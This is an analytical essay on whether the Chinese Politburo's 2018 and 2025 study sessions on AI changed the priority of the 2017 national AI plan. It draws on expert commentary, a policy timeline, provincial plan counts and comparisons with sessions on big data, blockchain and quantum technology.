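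Much of the speech was about self-reliance. Xi said China had to master high-end chips and basic software, and wanted hardware and software to be "autonomously controllable", meaning free of risky foreign dependencies. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum, read this as a direct response to American technology controls. Xi also promised support through taxation, government procurement and AI education at every stage of schooling. The 2018 readout did not mention international cooperation, but this one had a paragraph on it, in which Xi described AI as a potential "international public good" and offered help to developing countries.

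In a separate paragraph on risk, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, along with systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulatory action soon. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how consistent the readout was with earlier messages, and noted that it did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence. Wagner and Zhou thought the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position. They doubted it would speed up the rules much, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans.

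The comparison with 2018 supports Wagner and Zhou. In English, the 2025 paragraph has two sentences and about as many words as the two sentences from 2018, though the 2025 readout is much shorter. The 2017 plan and Xi's 2018 speech both included monitoring and early warning, and Hawking's warning was arguably stronger than "unprecedented risks and challenges". The change was that Xinhua now stated the concern openly, where officials across the country would read it. The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law six months later, which fits Singer's forecast but does not show that the session caused the amendment.

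## Whether the session raised the plan's political priority

When the plan was published in July 2017, it already had about as much formal backing as a Chinese policy can get. The Politburo Standing Committee had approved it before publication, as Li Meng said at the State Council Information Office briefing. The Standing Committee outranks the full Politburo, and the Politburo does not make formal decisions at study sessions, so the October 2018 session could not raise the plan's official status. It could still have brought the plan more attention, money or compliance.

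### What the leadership had already decided

Li also told reporters that Xi had written instructions on AI several times, urging officials to seize the opportunity, gain an early lead and speed up deployment. In March 2017, Premier Li Keqiang's annual work report had called for faster AI research and for turning more of it into products.

The most concrete early decision was to make AI the sixteenth of the state's large science projects, often called megaprojects. Li said the central leadership had already approved this by the time of the briefing. He wanted central and local governments, companies and private investors, including venture capital funds, to share the cost. The state would handle the core and long-range research and leave the rest to business. Li gave no budget, and the science ministry still had to publish guidelines before anyone could apply.

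The science ministry issued its first call for proposals on 12 October 2018, almost fifteen months after the briefing and nineteen days before the study session. The session therefore did not launch the project. It may have affected the timing, because study sessions usually take months to prepare and the ministry would probably have known that one on AI was coming. Even so, it would only have sped up a project the leadership had approved the year before.

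Xi's report to the Party congress in October 2017 had also called for integrating AI with the "real economy", meaning industries that produce goods and services rather than finance. A congress report sets the Party's line for five years, so a mention there arguably matters more than a study session. Triolo and Goodrich noticed a smaller sign of interest when two books on AI were visible on the shelves during Xi's New Year's address for 2018.

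### The case that the session raised the plan

The best argument for the session's importance is that the leadership had changed. Five of the seven members of the Standing Committee that approved the plan stepped down three months later, leaving only Xi and Li Keqiang. Most of the wider Politburo was also new. At the session, Xi took up the plan's themes in front of the new Politburo and told officials at all levels to coordinate better and increase policy support. Six Politburo members then ran provinces or province-level cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, and could direct local money to AI.

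There was also some risk that the plan would fade. In February 2018 Triolo and Goodrich asked whether it would end up like earlier government drives on the internet of things and big data, which seemed to have lost momentum. Xi's reminder at the study session made that less likely.

Gregory Allen met Chinese officials, military researchers and executives on four trips to China in the second half of 2018. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, he wrote that study sessions are reserved for high-priority issues on which leaders need outside expertise. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum on the 2025 session, described them as a way for Xi to signal his views to an industry and his preferences to the bureaucracy.

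But Allen also wrote that Xi's comments "reiterated the main conclusions" of the 2017 plan and of Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial policy. ChinaTalk's anonymous essayist made a similar point about study sessions in general, calling them "less inflection points than moments of crystallization". On this view, Xi uses a session to settle and broadcast a position he has already reached.

The two views are compatible, since a leader can show that something is important by repeating it. But the session raised the plan's priority only if officials did something afterwards that they would not otherwise have done. Xi's published remarks provide little evidence either way, because they did not assign the extra support to any agency or specify an amount or a deadline.

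### Before and after the session

| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | The government work report calls for faster AI research and commercial use |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the plan, and the science ministry announces the AI megaproject |
| October 2017 | Xi includes AI in the Party congress report; the planning commission invites AI projects for 2018 |
| November 2017 | The plan's implementation office and advisory committee hold their founding meeting; Shanghai issues its own AI plan |
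| December 2017 | The industry ministry issues a three-year AI action plan |
| Early 2018 | The military's National University of Defense Technology sets up two research centres for AI and unmanned systems |
| April 2018 | The education ministry issues an AI action plan for universities |
| 12 October 2018 | The science ministry issues the first call for the megaproject |
| **31 October 2018** | **The Politburo holds its study session on AI** |
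| November 2018 | The industry ministry invites companies to compete on key AI tasks |
| February 2019 | Beijing becomes the first national pilot zone for AI |
| 5 March 2019 | The government work report introduces the slogan "Intelligent Plus" |
| 19 March 2019 | A Party commission chaired by Xi approves guidelines on AI and the real economy |
| August 2019 | The science ministry publishes rules for more pilot zones |

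Policy work continued steadily after the session, but it had already been moving quickly. Each later measure also had earlier origins.

The industry ministry's competition came about a week after the session, too soon for the ministry to have designed it in response. It followed from the action plan of December 2017, which the ministry wrote to carry out the State Council's plan and the "spirit" of the Party congress. That action plan, in DigiChina's translation, set detailed targets for 2020. For example, facial recognition systems were to detect more than 97% of faces in complex moving scenes, and Chinese companies were to develop data centre chips capable of 128 trillion operations a second. At least one ministry had therefore turned the State Council's plan into specific technical tasks ten months before Xi asked for more support.

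The pilot zones also came from the plan, which called for national experiments with AI in places that already had a good base for it. The zones let local governments try out policies and uses of AI, and the ministry's 2019 rules aimed for about twenty zones by 2023. The session may have encouraged the ministry to start when it did. But the ministry also had its own reason to act, since it was running the plan and the first goals were due in 2020.

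In the 2019 work report, Li Keqiang used a new slogan, "Intelligent Plus", for upgrading manufacturing. It was modelled on "Internet Plus", which the government had promoted since 2015. The 2017 and 2018 reports had already mentioned AI.

The most plausible effect of the session is a decision made in March 2019, less than five months later. The Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform, a top Party body through which Xi oversees major policy changes, approved guidelines on the "deep integration" of AI and the real economy. This was a formal decision on AI alone, and Xi had spoken to the Politburo about the same subject. But the theme and much of the wording came from the 2017 congress report, and the industry ministry had already used them in its December 2017 action plan, so the commission might well have approved the guidelines without the session.

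The session cannot have been the origin of the megaproject, the ministry plans or the first wave of local policies, because they came before it. The order of events also cannot show that the session caused later decisions, since the session and those decisions may all have followed from the 2017 plan and Xi's existing interest in AI. ChinaTalk gives another example of this problem. A study session on military governance in July 2023 came before a wave of purges, in which nine generals were ousted that December. The session is unlikely to have caused the purges; more likely, Xi was already worried about the armed forces, and this led to both.

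Better evidence would be a later AI document that took something from the speech that was not in the 2017 plan, or a budget that rose after the session for no other apparent reason. Allen reported in February 2019 that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan to AI, and estimated total public spending in the tens of billions of dollars. Allen gave no yearly breakdown, so these figures cannot show a rise after October 2018. Governments are also unlikely to have arranged so much spending in the three months after the session.

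If the session was a signal to industry, investors do not seem to have acted on it in the short run. Total financing for Chinese AI companies fell from about 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019, according to figures cited by Zeng (2020) in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. This was the first fall after 18 years of growth. Financing might have fallen further without the session, but any boost it gave was too small to prevent the decline.

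### Did local governments need the signal?

Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist, argues that provinces and companies were already pursuing AI before the State Council issued its plan, and that the plan was largely an upgrade of their efforts. His account challenges the common view that Chinese AI policy is directed from the top down. Ten provincial-level governments issued 11 AI plans in 2015, and seven issued nine in 2016. Some governments issued plans in both years, so 14 of China's 31 provincial-level governments had AI plans before the national one.

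All 14 issued more plans after July 2017. Zeng thinks many of these were "old wine in a new bottle", existing policies that local officials relabelled as a response to Beijing in the hope of money and approval. The officials were also competing for the same companies and engineers, using tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies. Their targets suggest that nobody was coordinating them. Eleven provincial-level governments together aimed for a core AI industry of 344 billion yuan by 2020, more than twice the national target of 150 billion. Shanghai alone aimed for 100 billion.

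Zeng's count of early plans is somewhat generous. It includes, for example, Guangdong's February 2016 plan for "intelligent manufacturing", and factory automation is not quite the same as AI. The surge in plans after July 2017 also suggests that the State Council changed what local officials wrote, even if some only changed the label. So Zeng's evidence weakens the idea of a tightly run national campaign more than the idea that Beijing had influence.

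Much of the local rush to publish AI plans came before Xi spoke to the Politburo at the study session. Zeng reports that 11 provincial-level governments announced AI policies in 2017 and 2018 but does not break the figure down by month. Triolo and Goodrich's survey shows that at least nine provincial-level governments had published AI plans or policies by February 2018, eight months before the session. Provinces that wanted AI companies had plenty of reason to act without being told again.

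Zeng's argument also makes it harder to interpret what local governments did after the session. If officials routinely present their own projects as responses to the latest call from Beijing, a local plan that cites Xi's speech may not show that the speech changed local priorities. A general order to increase support leaves provinces free to spend on whatever they already wanted. It also doesn't settle which central agency is in charge of AI policy. By Zeng's account, four had been competing to run it.

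### Study sessions on other subjects

The number of sessions somewhat weakens Allen's point about high-priority issues. The new Politburo held nine in its first year, or about one every six weeks. Sessions have recently been slightly less frequent, with People's Daily Online's official list showing 25 between October 2022 and April 2026, or one every seven to eight weeks. Their subjects include World Trade Organization rules, the history of governing China's borderlands, employment, religion and disaster relief. All of these matter to the leadership in some way, but the Party is unlikely to have been adding about seven top priorities a year.

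A fairer comparison is with the same Politburo's sessions on other digital and advanced technologies.

The big data session in December 2017 also covered an existing policy, the action plan on big data that the State Council had issued in 2015. Xi called for government agencies and different parts of the economy to share more data. Triolo and Goodrich thought the earlier big data strategy had been lacklustre and that officials had probably folded it into the push on AI. If so, the session did little for big data as a separate priority, though it may have helped AI, which needs the data.

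Blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records that are hard to alter, had no comparable State Council plan when the Politburo studied it in October 2019. Six months later the planning commission included it in a list of "new infrastructure" that the government wanted to build. The industry ministry's 2021 guidelines, which quote Xi's remarks at the session, are the clearest case of a session influencing later policy. They fit the idea that a session can do more for a subject with little existing policy than for one with as much as AI had in 2018. But the quotation alone does not show that the ministry would have ignored blockchain without the session.

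The Politburo held its session on quantum technology on 16 October 2020, and within two weeks the Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the next five-year plan that named quantum information as a priority. The Party had been drafting those proposals for months, so the session was probably timed to coincide with them. Quantum communication and computing had also been among the original fifteen megaprojects since 2016.

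The AI session most resembles the sessions on big data and quantum technology, where the state had acted first and Xi then put his authority behind the policy. The AI session probably helped keep the plan on the new leadership's agenda, and it may have sped up some decisions in early 2019. There is little evidence of a larger effect.

### The second session, and whether there was a third

The Politburo held a second session on AI in April 2025, which is unusual for a technology. Big data, blockchain and quantum technology do not appear as subjects in the official list from October 2022 to April 2026. Defence, by contrast, had sessions in July 2023, July 2024 and July 2026. The second AI session shows that AI mattered to the leadership in 2025, but it is weak evidence about 2018. It came six and a half years later, after ChatGPT and DeepSeek had given the Politburo new reasons to study the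 subject.

The Politburo does not seem to have held a third session on AI by December 2026, though the public record is incomplete. The official list skips the 13th session, held in spring 2024 if the numbering follows the dates. The Epoch Times' *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026) noted that state media had not reported the 26th session either. That session must have taken place between late April and late July 2026. The Epoch Times is fiercely hostile to the Communist Party, but the gap in the numbering is easy to confirm.

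AI has also come up in Politburo study sessions on other subjects. In January 2026 the head of the research institute CAICT lectured the Politburo on "future industries". The 27th session, on 30 July 2026, was about military modernisation. Xinhua reported that Xi called for greater military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and for gradually building an "intelligentised" military system.
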